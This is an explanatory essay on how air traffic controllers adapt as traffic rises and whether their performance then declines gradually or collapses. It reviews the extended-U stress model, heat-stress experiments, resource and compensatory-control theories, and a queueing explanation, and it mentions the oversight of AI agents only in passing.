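# When Air Traffic Controllers Run Out of Ways to Adapt: Sudden Performance Breakdown and What It Implies for Overseeing AI Agents

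## What does it mean for a controller's adaptations to run out?

Air traffic control is the ground-based service that prevents aircraft from colliding and keeps traffic orderly. A tower controller watches one airport, largely through the window, and tells aircraft when to taxi, take off and land. An approach controller takes arriving aircraft tens of miles out and lines them up for the runway. An en-route controller uses a radar screen, often far from the traffic, to manage aircraft climbing, cruising or descending between airports. Each en-route controller is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace with set sides, floor and ceiling. Aircraft in a sector normally share one radio frequency, and the controller hands each one to a neighbouring controller as it leaves.

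Controllers work from what they call the picture, their mental grasp of where every aircraft is, where it is going and what to do about it next. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, treats the picture as central to the job: controllers build it from radar, radio and flight data, project it a few minutes ahead, and use the projection to choose their instructions.

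The most serious failure is a loss of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. In en-route airspace under radar, aircraft must usually be at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In most losses of separation, the two aircraft pass each other unharmed. Delays, late handovers and forgotten requests are less serious failures.

When traffic grows, controllers can maintain their performance by changing how they work, but only until they have no other way of working to switch to. People in aviation have long asked whether performance then declines gradually or collapses, and whether anyone can tell beforehand. The question now also matters to people who supervise AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction and can produce work faster than a person can check it.

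### Task load, workload and performance

Task load, workload and performance are easy to confuse. Task load is what the job demands of the controller, such as the number of aircraft, requests and conflicts to handle. Workload is how heavily those demands tax the controller. Researchers usually measure it by asking controllers to rate it or by recording bodily signals. Performance is the result, such as aircraft kept apart and delays avoided.

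In *Problems in the Assessment of Mental Load* (1974), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the three need not move together. More output generally takes more effort in physical labour, but in mental work, she argued, a person often has several methods that give equally acceptable results and require different amounts of thought. Someone who switches to a less demanding method can take on more without feeling much busier. A hypothetical half-hour in an en-route sector shows the effect.

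| Time | Aircraft | How the controller works | Self-rated workload (1–10) | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 7 | Grants shortcuts and tailors a solution to each aircraft | 4 | 0 |
| 14:10 | 10 | Talks faster, puts off optional requests | 5 | 0 |
| 14:20 | 12 | Keeps everyone on published routes with extra space between them | 5 | 0 |
| 14:30 | 14 | Asks a neighbour to hold back two arrivals; a colleague takes the telephone calls | 6 | 0 |

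Between 14:00 and 14:30, task load has doubled and workload has gone up by half, but safety, measured by losses of separation, has not changed. Now suppose a thunderstorm closes one of the published routes. At 14:00 the controller could have responded by taking away a few pilots' shortcuts, but by 14:30 the controller has already made all of those changes.

Performance stays level in this example only because the last column is a measure of safety. From 14:10, pilots lost their shortcuts, and two flew in circles. Controllers keep separation steady by giving pilots worse service, so whether "performance" has declined depends on whether one measures separation or service.

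The idea that controllers regulate their own workload goes back to studies of approach controllers in the 1970s, which Sperandio (1978) discussed in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*. A 2007 review by Shayne Loft and colleagues, *Modeling and Predicting Mental Workload in En Route Air Traffic Control*, found that task load is strongly related to workload, but that the relationship depends on how controllers set priorities, manage their mental effort and regulate their own performance. On this view, a model that counts only traffic will keep mispredicting workload until it includes the controller's choices.

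Sanderson, Mooij and Neal, who also co-wrote the review, published a test in the same year, *Investigating Sources of Mental Workload* (2007). They had 21 professional controllers work three half-hour runs in an Australian simulator and rate their workload every two minutes. A measure of task load designed for the purpose accounted for 38% of the variance in the ratings, and refitting its components to the data raised that only to 40%. Some of the remainder is surely noise, since people use a ten-point scale differently, and the runs covered only moderately high to high workload, which makes any correlation look weaker. But when the controllers watched the recordings and explained their ratings, they pointed more to the traffic they expected and were preparing for than to the traffic already on the frequency. More recent work also treats task load and workload as separate quantities. In *Predicting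 Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues set task load at three levels for 18 controllers and tried to estimate their workload from eye-tracking data.

### What a controller can still change

*Air Traffic Control Specialist Decision Making and Strategic Planning* (D'Arcy and Della Rocco, 2001) reports how many controllers mentioned each change in interviews. The interviewers asked 100 US controllers open questions, so the figures count only those who thought to mention a practice, and a low figure does not mean the practice is rare. The interviews did not establish the order in which controllers make these changes, but a rough order runs from what a controller can do alone within seconds to what needs other people.

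Controllers first try working faster, because they can do it without arranging anything. Twenty-one of the controllers said that very high workload made them think and act faster, and 12 said they made sure their communication was efficient. They can only speed up so far, because only one person can usefully speak on a frequency at a time. Rushing also limits how much time they can save. Bainbridge noted the general assumption that people under pressure speed up until they make too many mistakes, or shorten their messages until information is lost. A controller then has to repeat the instruction, which takes up the time saved.

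Controllers can next drop optional tasks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, tells controllers to give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts, and to use good judgment in ranking everything else. Practice approaches, which pilots fly for training, can wait, for example. But controllers often have to handle a postponed task later. The FAA (2025) revised its controllers' order to clarify that a delay to a practice approach is not meant to be indefinite and that the controller must tell the pilot how long a delay to expect. Once only separation and safety alerts remain, a controller has no more tasks to drop.

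People can also drop the wrong task. *Strategic Task Management*, a chapter in *Workload Transition*, a book on crews whose work goes abruptly from quiet to frantic, cites the airliner that crashed in the Everglades in 1972 while its crew focused on a landing-gear problem and failed to monitor their altitude. The chapter reports little data on whether people in real operations first drop the tasks they themselves consider least important.

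A controller can also settle for simpler solutions. In an early Sperandio study that Bainbridge describes, approach controllers handling four aircraft found the shortest way to the runway for each one. With eight, they sent the aircraft to a common stacking point with a standard approach, which was equally safe and required less knowledge of each aircraft. Among the US controllers, 43 said that under high workload they take the first satisfactory plan they think of, while 36 said they still weigh a few alternatives. Once every aircraft is on the standard route, the controller can't reduce the workload any further this way. Bad weather raises task load and can also remove this adaptation by making the standard routes unavailable. Seventy-nine of the 100 controllers named bad weather among the situations in which they find separation hardest to maintain, and some described its effect as losing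 options.

Widening the safety margin between aircraft usually saves the controller work. If two aircraft will pass ten miles apart instead of six, the controller doesn't have to keep checking them, and a pilot who turns late does no harm. Thirty controllers said they leave a larger margin when the sector is busy. But a larger margin uses up airspace, which a full sector lacks. Past some density, making room for one pair means moving a third aircraft, which takes another instruction and another check.

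Beyond this point the controller has to act on the traffic itself. Twenty-nine of those interviewed said they turn down pilots' requests that would add too much to their workload. A controller can also ask a neighbouring sector to slow or hold aircraft that have not yet arrived. This takes some minutes to have any effect and doesn't help with the aircraft already in the sector. It also adds to the work of another controller, who may be just as busy.

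The last measure is to get help, either by adding a second controller at the same position or by splitting the sector in two. Help adds new capacity, but unlike most of the other measures it takes time at the start, because somebody has to tell the newcomer what is going on. Sixteen controllers told D'Arcy and Della Rocco that one must learn to ask before it is too late, for instance before becoming too busy to brief the person who comes. One suggested calling for a type of assistant who needs no briefing. Fifteen said that controllers prefer not to ask because asking is a sign of weakness, and three said that sometimes nobody is available. Controllers are therefore likely to leave help until last, even though it requires more spare time than the other measures.

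### When nothing is left

According to Bainbridge, a person can cope as long as they have a method that meets the demands of the task and stays within their mental capacity. A controller's adaptations have run out when no such method remains. The controller can still try harder for a time, but performance deteriorates if the extra effort falls short or goes on long enough to cause fatigue.

David Woods, an engineer who studies how organisations cope with surprise, calls this condition saturation. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) defines a system as saturated when its responses to present demands have used up its range of adaptive behaviour. The risk of saturation depends on how much room for manoeuvre remains compared with how much the present and coming demands will need. The controller in the invented sector could have the same traffic at 14:30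 and be quite safe if it is about to thin out, or in serious trouble if a storm is on its way.

The limit also varies between controllers, and for the same controller over a day. Bainbridge reports that experienced controllers switch to economical methods sooner than novices do. In a memory study she cites, when the number of aircraft to handle rose from five to eleven, experienced controllers remembered more of them and inexperienced controllers remembered fewer. In the US interviews, becoming more cautious was the most common response to both high workload and tiredness, so a tired controller may have used some of the available slack before the traffic builds. Edwards (2013), in *Human Performance in Air Traffic Control*, found that such influences tend to occur together and that in combination they push controllers to the edge of performance, whereas most research had examined them one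 at a time.

### Three shapes of failure

If task load keeps rising after that point, performance could follow any of three courses. Which one it follows matters a good deal to whoever decides how much traffic a sector may take.

A controller's performance might decline gradually as traffic increases. With 15 aircraft the controller makes one late handover, with 16 there are two, and with 17 there is a close call. Each added aircraft hurts performance a little more than the last, and the small failures serve as a warning of the large ones.

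Performance might drop suddenly at a threshold, so that nothing goes wrong with up to 15 aircraft and several things go wrong with 16. Woods calls this pattern brittleness, a rapid fall-off when events push a system past its boundary, and the extended-U model of stress and performance predicts it. Laboratory results can combine gradual decline with a sudden drop. Szalma and Teo (2012) found that accuracy declined as demand rose, then fell sharply at the highest levels. If there is a threshold, a clean record with 15 aircraft is poor evidence of how a controller will perform with 16.

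Or performance might drop and stay down after the load falls, which engineers call hysteresis. A controller who fails at 16 aircraft may then be unable to manage 14, even though 14 was manageable ten minutes earlier. Someone who has lost the picture must rebuild it while aircraft keep moving and unanswered calls pile up, and may not recover until traffic is down to eight or nine.

Group averages can hide whether individual controllers decline gradually or fail abruptly. If one controller fails abruptly at 13 aircraft, another at 16 and another at 19, the group's average performance declines gradually even though no individual's does. A study has to follow individual controllers as their load rises to distinguish the two patterns.

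### Sudden and unannounced

A sudden failure can have warning signs, though it is easily mistaken for one that nobody could have seen coming. "Sudden" describes how fast performance drops once it starts to drop, while "unannounced" means that nothing noticeable changed beforehand. A gradual failure can also be unannounced.

The controller in the invented example would fail suddenly, but a colleague at the next desk would have had half an hour of warning from the clipped messages, the refused shortcuts and the call to the neighbouring sector. The adaptations that keep the error count at zero are visible, at least to someone who knows how that controller normally works. Sperandio noted that because controllers change their procedures gradually as demand rises, researchers can use the changes as an indirect measure of load.

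In the reverse case, a person's performance declines slowly without their noticing. Bainbridge cites Frederic Bartlett's wartime work on fatigue, in which tired operators were unaware that their methods had changed and their performance had worsened. Failures can also be both sudden and without warning. Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues write in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems* that accumulating damage can make control fragile in feedback systems from aircraft to living bodies. This fragility tends to go unnoticed until a small disturbance tips the system into instability.

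The usefulness of a warning sign therefore depends on who could notice it and how early. A controller who realises at 14:34 that they are losing control of the sector has had some warning, but it is of little use if briefing a helper takes two minutes and the conflict is one minute away.

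## What does the extended-U model claim, and has it survived testing?

The best-known version of the prediction that performance holds steady and then drops comes from *A dynamic model of stress and sustained attention* (Hancock and Warm, 1989). Hancock and Warm wanted to replace an older curve, the inverted U, on which performance improves as stress rises from nothing, peaks at a moderate level and then declines. If the inverted U held for air traffic control, a controller would do best at one particular level of traffic and a little worse with each additional aircraft, with no long stretch in which the controller adapts and performance stays the same.

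### The older curve

Psychologists usually call the inverted U the Yerkes-Dodson law, after two Americans who in 1908 trained mice to choose between two passages and gave them an electric shock for each wrong choice. According to *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships*, mice learning an easy discrimination did steadily better as arousal increased. Only those learning a harder one showed the inverted U, improving up to a moderate level of arousal and getting worse at the highest. Later experimenters replicated the findings in cats, rats and people.

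Yerkes and Dodson, however, varied the strength of a shock and did not measure arousal, an idea that others added later. *En artikkel for alle arstider* (2017), a Norwegian account of the law's history, says early readers took it to be about the best amount of punishment, drive or motivation. In the 1950s the Canadian psychologist D. O. Hebb proposed that the brain has a general state of arousal, which stimulation from inside or outside the body can raise, and the law was revived as a law about arousal. Noise, heat or a deadline could then replace shock strength on the horizontal axis. *From law to folklore*, which examines how managerial psychology came to treat the curve as a scientific law of work stress, finds the evidence for it inadequate.

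In *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, Hancock and Ganey (2003) called for abandoning the Yerkes-Dodson law. They argued that Yerkes and Dodson's work on animals learning under compulsion bears only loosely on how people perform under stress, and that arousal had failed as the single explanation for the curve. The objection about arousal is more serious than the one about animals, which is fair but not decisive because a result in mice can also hold for people.

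Hancock (1986), in *Sustained Attention Under Thermal Stress*, had already described a problem with the idea in research on heat. To explain mixed experimental results, the psychologist E. C. Poulton had proposed that mild heat raises arousal, that lassitude and a slow rise in body temperature then lower it, and that a more abrupt rise raises it again. This account can fit almost any result afterwards, but Hancock objected that it gives no way to predict which conditions will raise arousal and which will lower it.

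### What Hancock and Warm proposed

Earlier researchers often treated heat or noise as the stress and the task as a way to measure the damage. Hancock and Warm treated the task itself as a main source of stress. Watching a screen for a rare signal is stressful even in a quiet room at a comfortable temperature, and heat or noise adds to that stress. This makes the model attractive for air traffic control, where much of the stress comes from the traffic.

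Their diagram shows stress along the horizontal axis, from far too little stimulation on the left to far too much on the right, and how well a person is adapting on the vertical axis. The curves are nested arches, each with a long flat top and steep sides. According to Szalma and Teo, who call the model the dynamic adaptability theory, the arches surround a narrow central band where ordinary fluctuations require no adjustment. The smallest arch covers the range of stress in which a person feels comfortable. A wider one covers psychological adaptability, the range in which a person has enough attention to keep performance up. The widest covers physiological adaptability, the range in which the body can keep its temperature and other vital conditions stable.

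A person whose stress rises from the middle of the diagram reaches the edges of these arches in order, starting with the limit of comfort. Past that limit, the work feels harder and takes more effort, but the results stay the same. The controller in the invented sector, whose workload rating rose from 4 to 6 while losses of separation stayed at zero, would be in this range. If stress keeps rising, the person reaches the limit of psychological adaptability, and performance falls, either despite extra effort or because the person gives up. Physical failure, such as loss of consciousness, comes last. The left half of the diagram has the same limits for a person with too little to do, though Szalma and Teo note a lack of direct evidence for that half in complex mental tasks.

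Hancock and Warm call the region beyond a limit dynamic instability. Within the limit, a person can absorb a disturbance. When another aircraft calls, the controller works a little harder and the situation settles. Beyond the limit, the controller has no spare attention, and the next call arrives before the last problem is resolved. Under the model, the change at the limit could be steep but continuous, or it could be a break, which Hancock and Warm call a catastrophe cusp, where a tiny increase in stress tips a person from one state into another.

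Because the arch for attention lies inside the arch for the body, attention should fail while the body is still regulating itself. Hancock had concluded from this idea in 1986 that a demanding mental task could give early warning that someone in extreme heat is close to physical breakdown. Traffic is unlikely to cause physical breakdown in controllers, so the more useful prediction for them is that discomfort comes before failure. Workload should therefore rise before performance drops, and a supervisor who asks about workload should get some warning.

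### Where the idea came from

The idea in Hancock and Warm's paper grew out of experiments on people trying to concentrate in hot rooms. Most of these experiments tested vigilance, the ability to keep watching or listening for rare signals. In the founding experiment, published in 1950, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had men watch a pointer jump round a clock face once a second and report the occasional double jump. He tested them at four temperatures on the effective temperature scale, which also accounts for humidity and air movement. The men did best at 26 °C and worse at 21, 31 and 36 °C. Other psychologists saw an inverted U in these results and concluded that mild heat helps people concentrate.

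Hancock noticed that the men's deep body temperature stayed stable only at 26 °C. They wore only gym shorts and sat in moving air, and at 21 °C their deep body temperature fell by about 0.6 °C over two hours. At 31 and 36 °C it rose, because above an effective temperature of about 29.4 °C the body gains heat faster than it can lose it. On this reading, the men did best at 26 °C because their body temperature was stable, not because the warmth improved their attention.

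Hancock then sorted several decades of experiments by whether the volunteers' deep body temperature had changed. Vigilance generally got worse when body temperature was rising or falling, but stayed the same when it was steady, even in a very hot room. For example, volunteers who spent at most half an hour at an effective temperature of nearly 34 °C showed no decline. Hancock thought this was because their bodies had not had time to warm up.

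One experiment separated the effect of air temperature from that of body temperature particularly well. Seven volunteers walked on a treadmill in air as hot as 50 °C while they listened for signals. When the experimenters cooled them, their body temperature and detection rate stayed steady. Without the cooling, they warmed up and missed more signals.

Hancock also inferred the shape of the decline from the runs without cooling. Missed signals increased at an accelerating rate as the body warmed, much as body temperature does once a person can no longer shed heat. This is weaker evidence of a steep fall than it appears, because some of the acceleration may come from how Hancock calculated the rate. The hottest runs ended early, when volunteers reached exhaustion or a safety limit, so Hancock divided the percentage of missed signals by the minutes on watch. For the same percentage of missed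 signals, a shorter run gives a larger figure.

The oddest results came from experiments that raised people's body temperature and then held it steady. In one study, experimenters warmed twelve volunteers by up to 2 °C and kept them at that temperature with a suit full of heated air. At the higher temperatures, the volunteers detected signals faster and more accurately than normal, though their mental addition got worse. The 1989 diagram has a flat top, so it doesn't obviously allow for this kind of improvement.

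Individuals also varied a good deal. Hancock reviewed a 1963 experiment with 24 people in which temperature had no significant effect on average. But five people did better as the heat strain on their bodies increased, five did worse, five followed something like an inverted U, and the other nine showed no significant pattern.

### The treadmill test

Doohan, Stewart and colleagues (2022), in *Modified Stroop task performance when wearing protective clothing in the heat*, set out to test the model's shape directly. Seventeen fit young men walked on a treadmill at 4 km/h for up to two hours. The trials covered three kinds of protective clothing and three simulated climates, equivalent to 21, 30 and 37 °C on an index that combines air temperature, humidity, wind and radiant heat. The men did a Stroop task before the walk, every half hour during it and at the end. In this task, the word "red"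 may appear in blue letters, and the person must respond to the colour and ignore the word. The researchers combined speed and accuracy into a single score.

The men's core temperature rose as high as 39 °C, about two degrees above normal, with no detectable effect on their scores, whether word and colour agreed or conflicted. The task could detect some differences, because men whose blood was more concentrated before the exercise, a sign that they had drunk too little, responded more slowly. Doohan and colleagues concluded that performance had not followed the shape the model predicts.

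They were looking for an initial improvement, then a plateau, then a decline, which is not quite Hancock and Warm's curve. The extended U does rise at the far left, where a person with too little stimulation gets more of it, but someone at rest in a comfortable room is already on the flat top. *Do extreme temperatures affect cognition?*, a 2024 review of research on firefighters, makes the same mistake when it describes the model as one in which stress at first enhances performance. Both papers add the rising half of the inverted U to the curve that was supposed to replace it. The mistake is partly excusable, because Szalma and Teo allow that people who are still comfortable may improve by putting in more effort. But the model doesn't predict an initial improvement for these people, so only the missing decline can count against it.

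Even the absence of a decline is weaker evidence than it seems, because Doohan and colleagues modeled the effect of temperature with a parabola (a second-degree polynomial), which curves gradually along its whole length. It fits poorly if performance stays level up to, say, 38.7 °C and then drops, especially if few measurements come from the hottest end. The analysis could therefore have missed a small drop, though it probably would have detected a large one.

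*In defense of the maximal adaptability model* (Hancock, 2022) defended the extended-U model the same year, under its other common name. A defender can argue that if the task was undemanding and the men's body temperature was stable, they were still on the diagram's plateau, where the model predicts a flat result. It is plausible that the task was undemanding, since a fit young man can concentrate on a Stroop test for a few minutes every half hour and then go back to walking. It is harder to accept that body temperature was stable, at least in the hotter runs. A core temperature that climbs to 39 °C is not stable, and Hancock's 1986 review had identified a climbing temperature as the condition that harms vigilance.

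### What other heat experiments add

Several experiments have found that heat impairs performance on hard tasks but not easy ones, which gives some support to the argument that the Stroop task was too undemanding. Gaoua, Racinais and colleagues (2011), in *Alterations in cognitive performance during passive hyperthermia are task dependent*, put 16 people in air at 50 °C, where their core temperature averaged 38.6 °C. Their working memory got worse, but their performance on attention tests did not. In *Effect of Passive Hyperthermia on Working Memory Resources*, people with a core temperature of 39.1 °C solved about as many problems as usual on the easier version of a planning task but fewer on the harder version.

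Piil, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2019), in *Heat Acclimation Does Not Protect Trained Males from Hyperthermia-Induced Impairments*, tested 13 men after about 15 minutes in hot air and again once exercise had raised their core temperature by 2.8 °C. Their scores did not fall in the first test, but their performance on complex tasks got worse in the second, and 28 days of training in the heat did not prevent this. According to *The Impact of Different Environmental Conditions on Cognitive Function*, it was generally accepted by 2016 that heat affects simple tasks less than complex ones.

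These results fit the idea that heat and the task draw on the same limited attention, but they are harder to reconcile with another part of the theory. In 1986 Hancock held that any disturbance of deep body temperature was enough to affect vigilance, and remarked that vigilance seemed, paradoxically, to suffer sooner than performance on complex tasks. Gaoua and colleagues found attention intact and the more complex task impaired. The difference between a two-hour watch and a short attention test may explain the conflict. But "undemanding" then has no fixed meaning, and a defence of the model that relies on it needs an independent measure of demand.

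Another limitation is that experiments comparing one hot condition with one cool one can show that performance fell, but not whether it fell gradually or suddenly.

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) report results in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Physiological and Neural Changes Underlying Cognitive Performance* that bear on whether the plateau is flat. Thirty healthy young adults sat for two hours at 32 °C and, in a separate session, at 22 °C. In the hotter session, their distress scores were 27% higher than in the cooler one, and they responded 3.4% (about 28 milliseconds) more slowly to conflicting Stroop items. Their best time on a number-search task was 13.6% worse, but their average time after two hours and their Stroop accuracy showed no clear change.

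The researchers measured skin temperature but not core temperature, so it is unclear whether the volunteers' bodies were stable in Hancock's sense. If they were, the plateau slopes slightly. The result also makes it harder to argue that a Stroop task is too easy for heat to affect, although a study of 17 men could easily miss an effect this small.

Some reviewers still see an inverted U. *Shifting focus*, a 2023 review of how people adapt to heat, describes performance improving up to a core temperature of about 38.5 °C, levelling off, and then declining above about 39 °C, with complex tasks affected first. Some results from firefighters fit the rising part of the curve. In one experiment in *Do extreme temperatures affect cognition?*, firefighters reacted faster after an 18-minute exercise in temperatures of up to 82 °C than before it, though their core temperature had risen by only 0.7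 °C. Researchers also reported improved performance after another exercise, in which core temperatures reached 41 °C. An improvement at 41 °C would be hard to reconcile with either curve, but the firefighters were tested after the exercise, so the tests did not measure how well they were thinking during it.

### Could any result count against the model?

*Do extreme temperatures affect cognition?* suggests that the firefighters may have reacted faster because the heat was not severe enough to compete for their attention. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* explains impaired thinking during long, intense military exercises by proposing that the soldiers had probably exceeded their limits of adaptability. Either explanation may be right, but if we infer from people's performance whether they were within their limits, no result can contradict the model. Hancock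 had made the same complaint about arousal.

This objection only partly applies to the heat version of the model. According to this version, the body cannot keep up above a certain effective temperature, and the damage comes from a changing core temperature, which can be measured with a thermometer. An experimenter can heat the room while cooling the volunteer, as in the treadmill study with artificial cooling. If the cooled volunteers' performance had declined, that would have counted against the model.

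No instrument measures mental load the way a thermometer measures temperature. Szalma and Teo acknowledge that researchers risk circular reasoning if they call a task too stressful because people react strongly to it. To avoid this, they write, researchers need a unit for the task's demands that does not depend on the reaction.

In a fair test, the experimenters would choose a measure of task load before seeing any results and use separate sessions to estimate each person's limit. They would pick a task on which performance is known to deteriorate at some attainable load, so that nobody could blame a flat result on an easy task. They would take most measurements near the predicted limit, and specify beforehand how steep a fall must be to count as a drop and how much decline the plateau may contain. In a heat study, they would also specify how fast core temperature must change to count as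 unstable. A person who went well past the predicted limit without trouble, or who declined steadily from the start, would then be evidence against the model. Doohan and colleagues and Hancock could have agreed on most of these points before the treadmill experiment began.

### A test with task load

Researchers can test the order of the limits without knowing where any of them lies, because workload should rise sharply at a lower load than the one at which performance drops. Szalma and Teo tested this with 318 students, who watched for two-digit numbers whose digits were the same or differed by one. Every student worked with one, two, four and eight displays, in varying order. New numbers appeared 8, 12, 16 or 20 times a minute, depending on the student's group.

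| New numbers per minute | Signals detected with one display | Signals detected with eight displays | Self-rated workload with eight displays (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 55% | 53 |
| 12 | 93% | 51% | 51 |
| 16 | 90% | 49% | 52 |
| 20 | 88% | 28% | 56 |

With eight displays, detection declined only a little over the three slower rates and then fell by more than 40% at the fastest. This is roughly the shape the model predicts, although the students were already missing about half the signals before the drop. The model also predicts that workload will rise sharply before performance falls, and this did not happen. Workload rose with the number of displays, but without a sharp early increase, and it went up by only four points between 16 and 20 numbers a minute, when detection fell most. A supervisor relying on the workload ratings would have had little warning of that fall. Szalma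 and Teo judged their results broadly consistent with the model but concluded that comfort does not always decline before performance does.

The sudden drop has its own problems as evidence. Different students worked at each rate, so no one was tested at both 16 and 20 numbers a minute. The numbers also stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, which a preliminary trial had shown to be the shortest time in which people could scan all eight displays. At 20 a minute, a new set arrived every three seconds, leaving half a second between sets, so performance may have dropped because the students lacked time rather than attention.

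### How far this applies to traffic

The extended-U model gives researchers a reason to look for a level stretch and a steep fall in controllers' performance, but it is not evidence that either occurs. The temperatures, thresholds and slopes from the heat experiments can't be converted into numbers of aircraft, and the number of aircraft doesn't by itself determine workload, since fourteen on parallel routes may be less work than eight that converge. No known bodily process makes a controller lose control of traffic in the way that the body loses control of its temperature in heat stroke.

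Vigilance is also only part of the job. Mackworth's men had to stay alert while very little happened. A controller in a busy sector has to talk, decide and remember which tasks are unfinished, and may have few quiet moments in which attention could lapse.

A bigger difference is that controllers can change their own load. The diagram's horizontal axis represents external demands that do not depend on the person's response. Mackworth's men could not turn down the heat, and Szalma and Teo's students could not ask for fewer displays. A controller can reduce the demands by refusing a shortcut or asking a neighbouring sector to hold two arrivals. If a controller's performance stays level, the reason may therefore be extra effort, as in the model, or an easier task. Which one it is affects what options the controller has left if demand rises again.

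Hancock's review suggests that controllers should hold out longer than student volunteers. Practised people suffered less in the heat, presumably because a familiar task takes less attention. Such skill would raise the load at which performance starts to fall, but it would not necessarily make the fall more gradual.

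## Why might performance fall suddenly and not by degrees?

A shortage of attention alone doesn't explain a sudden failure. A controller with enough attention for 15 aircraft who receives a sixteenth could handle 15 properly and neglect one, or handle all 16 slightly less well. For performance to drop as steeply as the extended-U model predicts, something must hide the shortage until it is large or make it worse once it begins. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could do this, and others that would produce only a gradual decline.

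### Limited resources

In 1975 the psychologist Donald Norman and the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow proposed that mental processes compete for limited resources, such as processing effort and memory. *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening*, a 2026 paper on hearing, explains that they called a task resource-limited if the result depends mainly on how many resources a person gives it, and data-limited if it depends mainly on the information available. For a controller, listening to a pilot through heavy static is data-limited, because concentrating harder will not recover a call sign that the static has drowned out. Comparing ten flight paths for possible conflicts is mostly resource-limited.

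The distinction gives a simple reason why performance can stay level at first. While a controller has more attention than the traffic needs, losing a little of it does not affect the result. Once the surplus is gone, performance starts to decline. Norman and Bobrow thought overloaded people usually get worse smoothly rather than failing outright, a principle they called graceful degradation.

Their curve also has a sudden jump. According to Smith (2003), in *Course Handout*, a person needs some minimum of resources to do a task at all. At that minimum, performance jumps from zero to a base rate, and it rises from there as resources increase. As a person's resources shrink, then, performance declines gradually until it reaches the base rate, then drops to zero. This seems plausible for any task that can't be partly done. For example, a controller must hold the paths of two aircraft in mind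 together to judge whether they will conflict, and can't make even a partial judgment by attending to only one.

Even so, a sector involves many such tasks. If each has its own minimum, the controller will fail at them one at a time, and performance across the sector will decline in small steps. A sudden drop would require many tasks to reach their minimums at the same time.

Performance is more likely to fall suddenly if all the tasks draw on the same pool of mental effort. *A multidisciplinary approach of workload assessment in real-job situations* describes an early model with a single pool, in which performance breaks down once a demanding task saturates it. The paper contrasts this with multiple resource theory, which has separate pools for spatial and verbal material and for seeing and hearing. With separate pools, a controller listening to a busy radio frequency might fall behind on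 telephone calls but still monitor the radar screen well.

A fixed limit on capacity doesn't imply a collapse either. *Capacity Limits Lead to Information Bottlenecks in Ongoing Rapid Motor Behaviors* describes computer simulations of systems with several processing stages. Their output rose until the stage with the least capacity was full, then stayed level however much more input arrived. A controller who worked this way and could handle 20 requests an hour would handle 80% of requests if 25 arrived each hour and 67% if 30 arrived. But this gradual decline assumes that the requests the controller doesn't handle go away.

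Critics also object to the idea of resources itself. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* calls it a general-purpose metaphor that mixes attention and memory with effort and is hard to measure. The idea also doesn't explain why people's minds wander during easy monitoring, when they should have resources to spare. Without an independent measure of resources, researchers can find the minimum a task needs only by seeing where performance fails. This reasoning is circular, a problem the extended-U model shares.

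### Protecting the main task

In 1997, the psychologist Robert Hockey offered a different reason why performance can stay level for a while. His theory of compensatory control holds that people protect the task they care about most and let other things suffer. 1cademy's *Compensatory Control Model*, a short outline of the theory, describes two levels of control. In well-practised work under little stress, an automatic level keeps performance on target. When an internal "effort monitor" detects demands that the automatic level can't meet, a supervisory level takes over and the person puts in more effort. In Hockey's theory, the person may instead accept a lower standard.

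Hockey expected the hidden effects of pressure to take four forms. A controller might fall behind on secondary tasks, such as answering the telephone. The controller might also switch to simpler methods, such as putting every aircraft on a standard route, or might show bodily strain, such as a faster heart rate. After the rush, the controller may still prefer whatever takes the least effort, even when the traffic no longer calls for it.

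Research on pilots supports part of this. *Cognitive Framework for Aircraft Piloting*, a 2026 review, describes experiments in which pilots listened for target sounds while flying. They reacted to the sounds more slowly and gave more false alarms in demanding flight scenarios. However, the review reports that higher workload also reduced perception, problem-solving and mental flexibility, so people protect the main task only partly.

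The theory leaves open whether the main task will fail gradually or suddenly. Someone who lowers the standard a little at a time will decline gradually, but someone who keeps to the original standard until they have no effort left may fail suddenly. The theory does predict that duration matters, because long periods of intense stress can exhaust a person's effort. A controller might manage 14 aircraft for twenty minutes but not for two hours. An experiment that raises traffic quickly could therefore measure a higher limit than one that raises it slowly, even with the same controllers.

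### The waiting line

Performance can also fall steeply without any change in the person. Suppose someone handles items one at a time, in the order they arrive, and each takes three minutes on average. Both the arrivals and the handling times vary at random. Twenty items an hour would fill all of the person's time, but long waits begin well below that rate, so even 18 or 19 an hour may be too many.

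Let s be the average handling time and ρ (rho) the share of time the person is busy, which equals the arrival rate multiplied by s. Let T be the average time from an item's arrival to its completion, and L the average number of items present. A new item finds L others ahead of it, on average. In the standard model, handling times are so irregular that even a half-finished item still needs s minutes on average, so the new item must wait L × s minutes and then takes s minutes itself. This gives T = s(L + 1). But L also equals the arrival rate multiplied by T, because an item that stays longer overlaps with more arrivals. Putting the two together gives T = s + ρT, or

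T = s/(1 − ρ).

With s at three minutes, the formula gives these results.

| Items per hour | Share of time busy | Average time to completion | Average number present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | 7.5 minutes | 1.5 |
| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes | 19 |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 12 to 16 items an hour adds seven and a half minutes, and going from 18 to 19 adds thirty. This happens because the person has less idle time in which to catch up when several items arrive together, not because they have become tired, stressed or careless. Their idle time falls from 24 minutes an hour at 12 items to only three at 19.

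Items wait because they arrive at irregular intervals and take varying amounts of time to handle. If 18 items an hour arrived at even intervals and each took exactly three minutes, none would wait. If arrivals were random but each item still took exactly three minutes, the average time to completion would be 16.5 minutes instead of 30.

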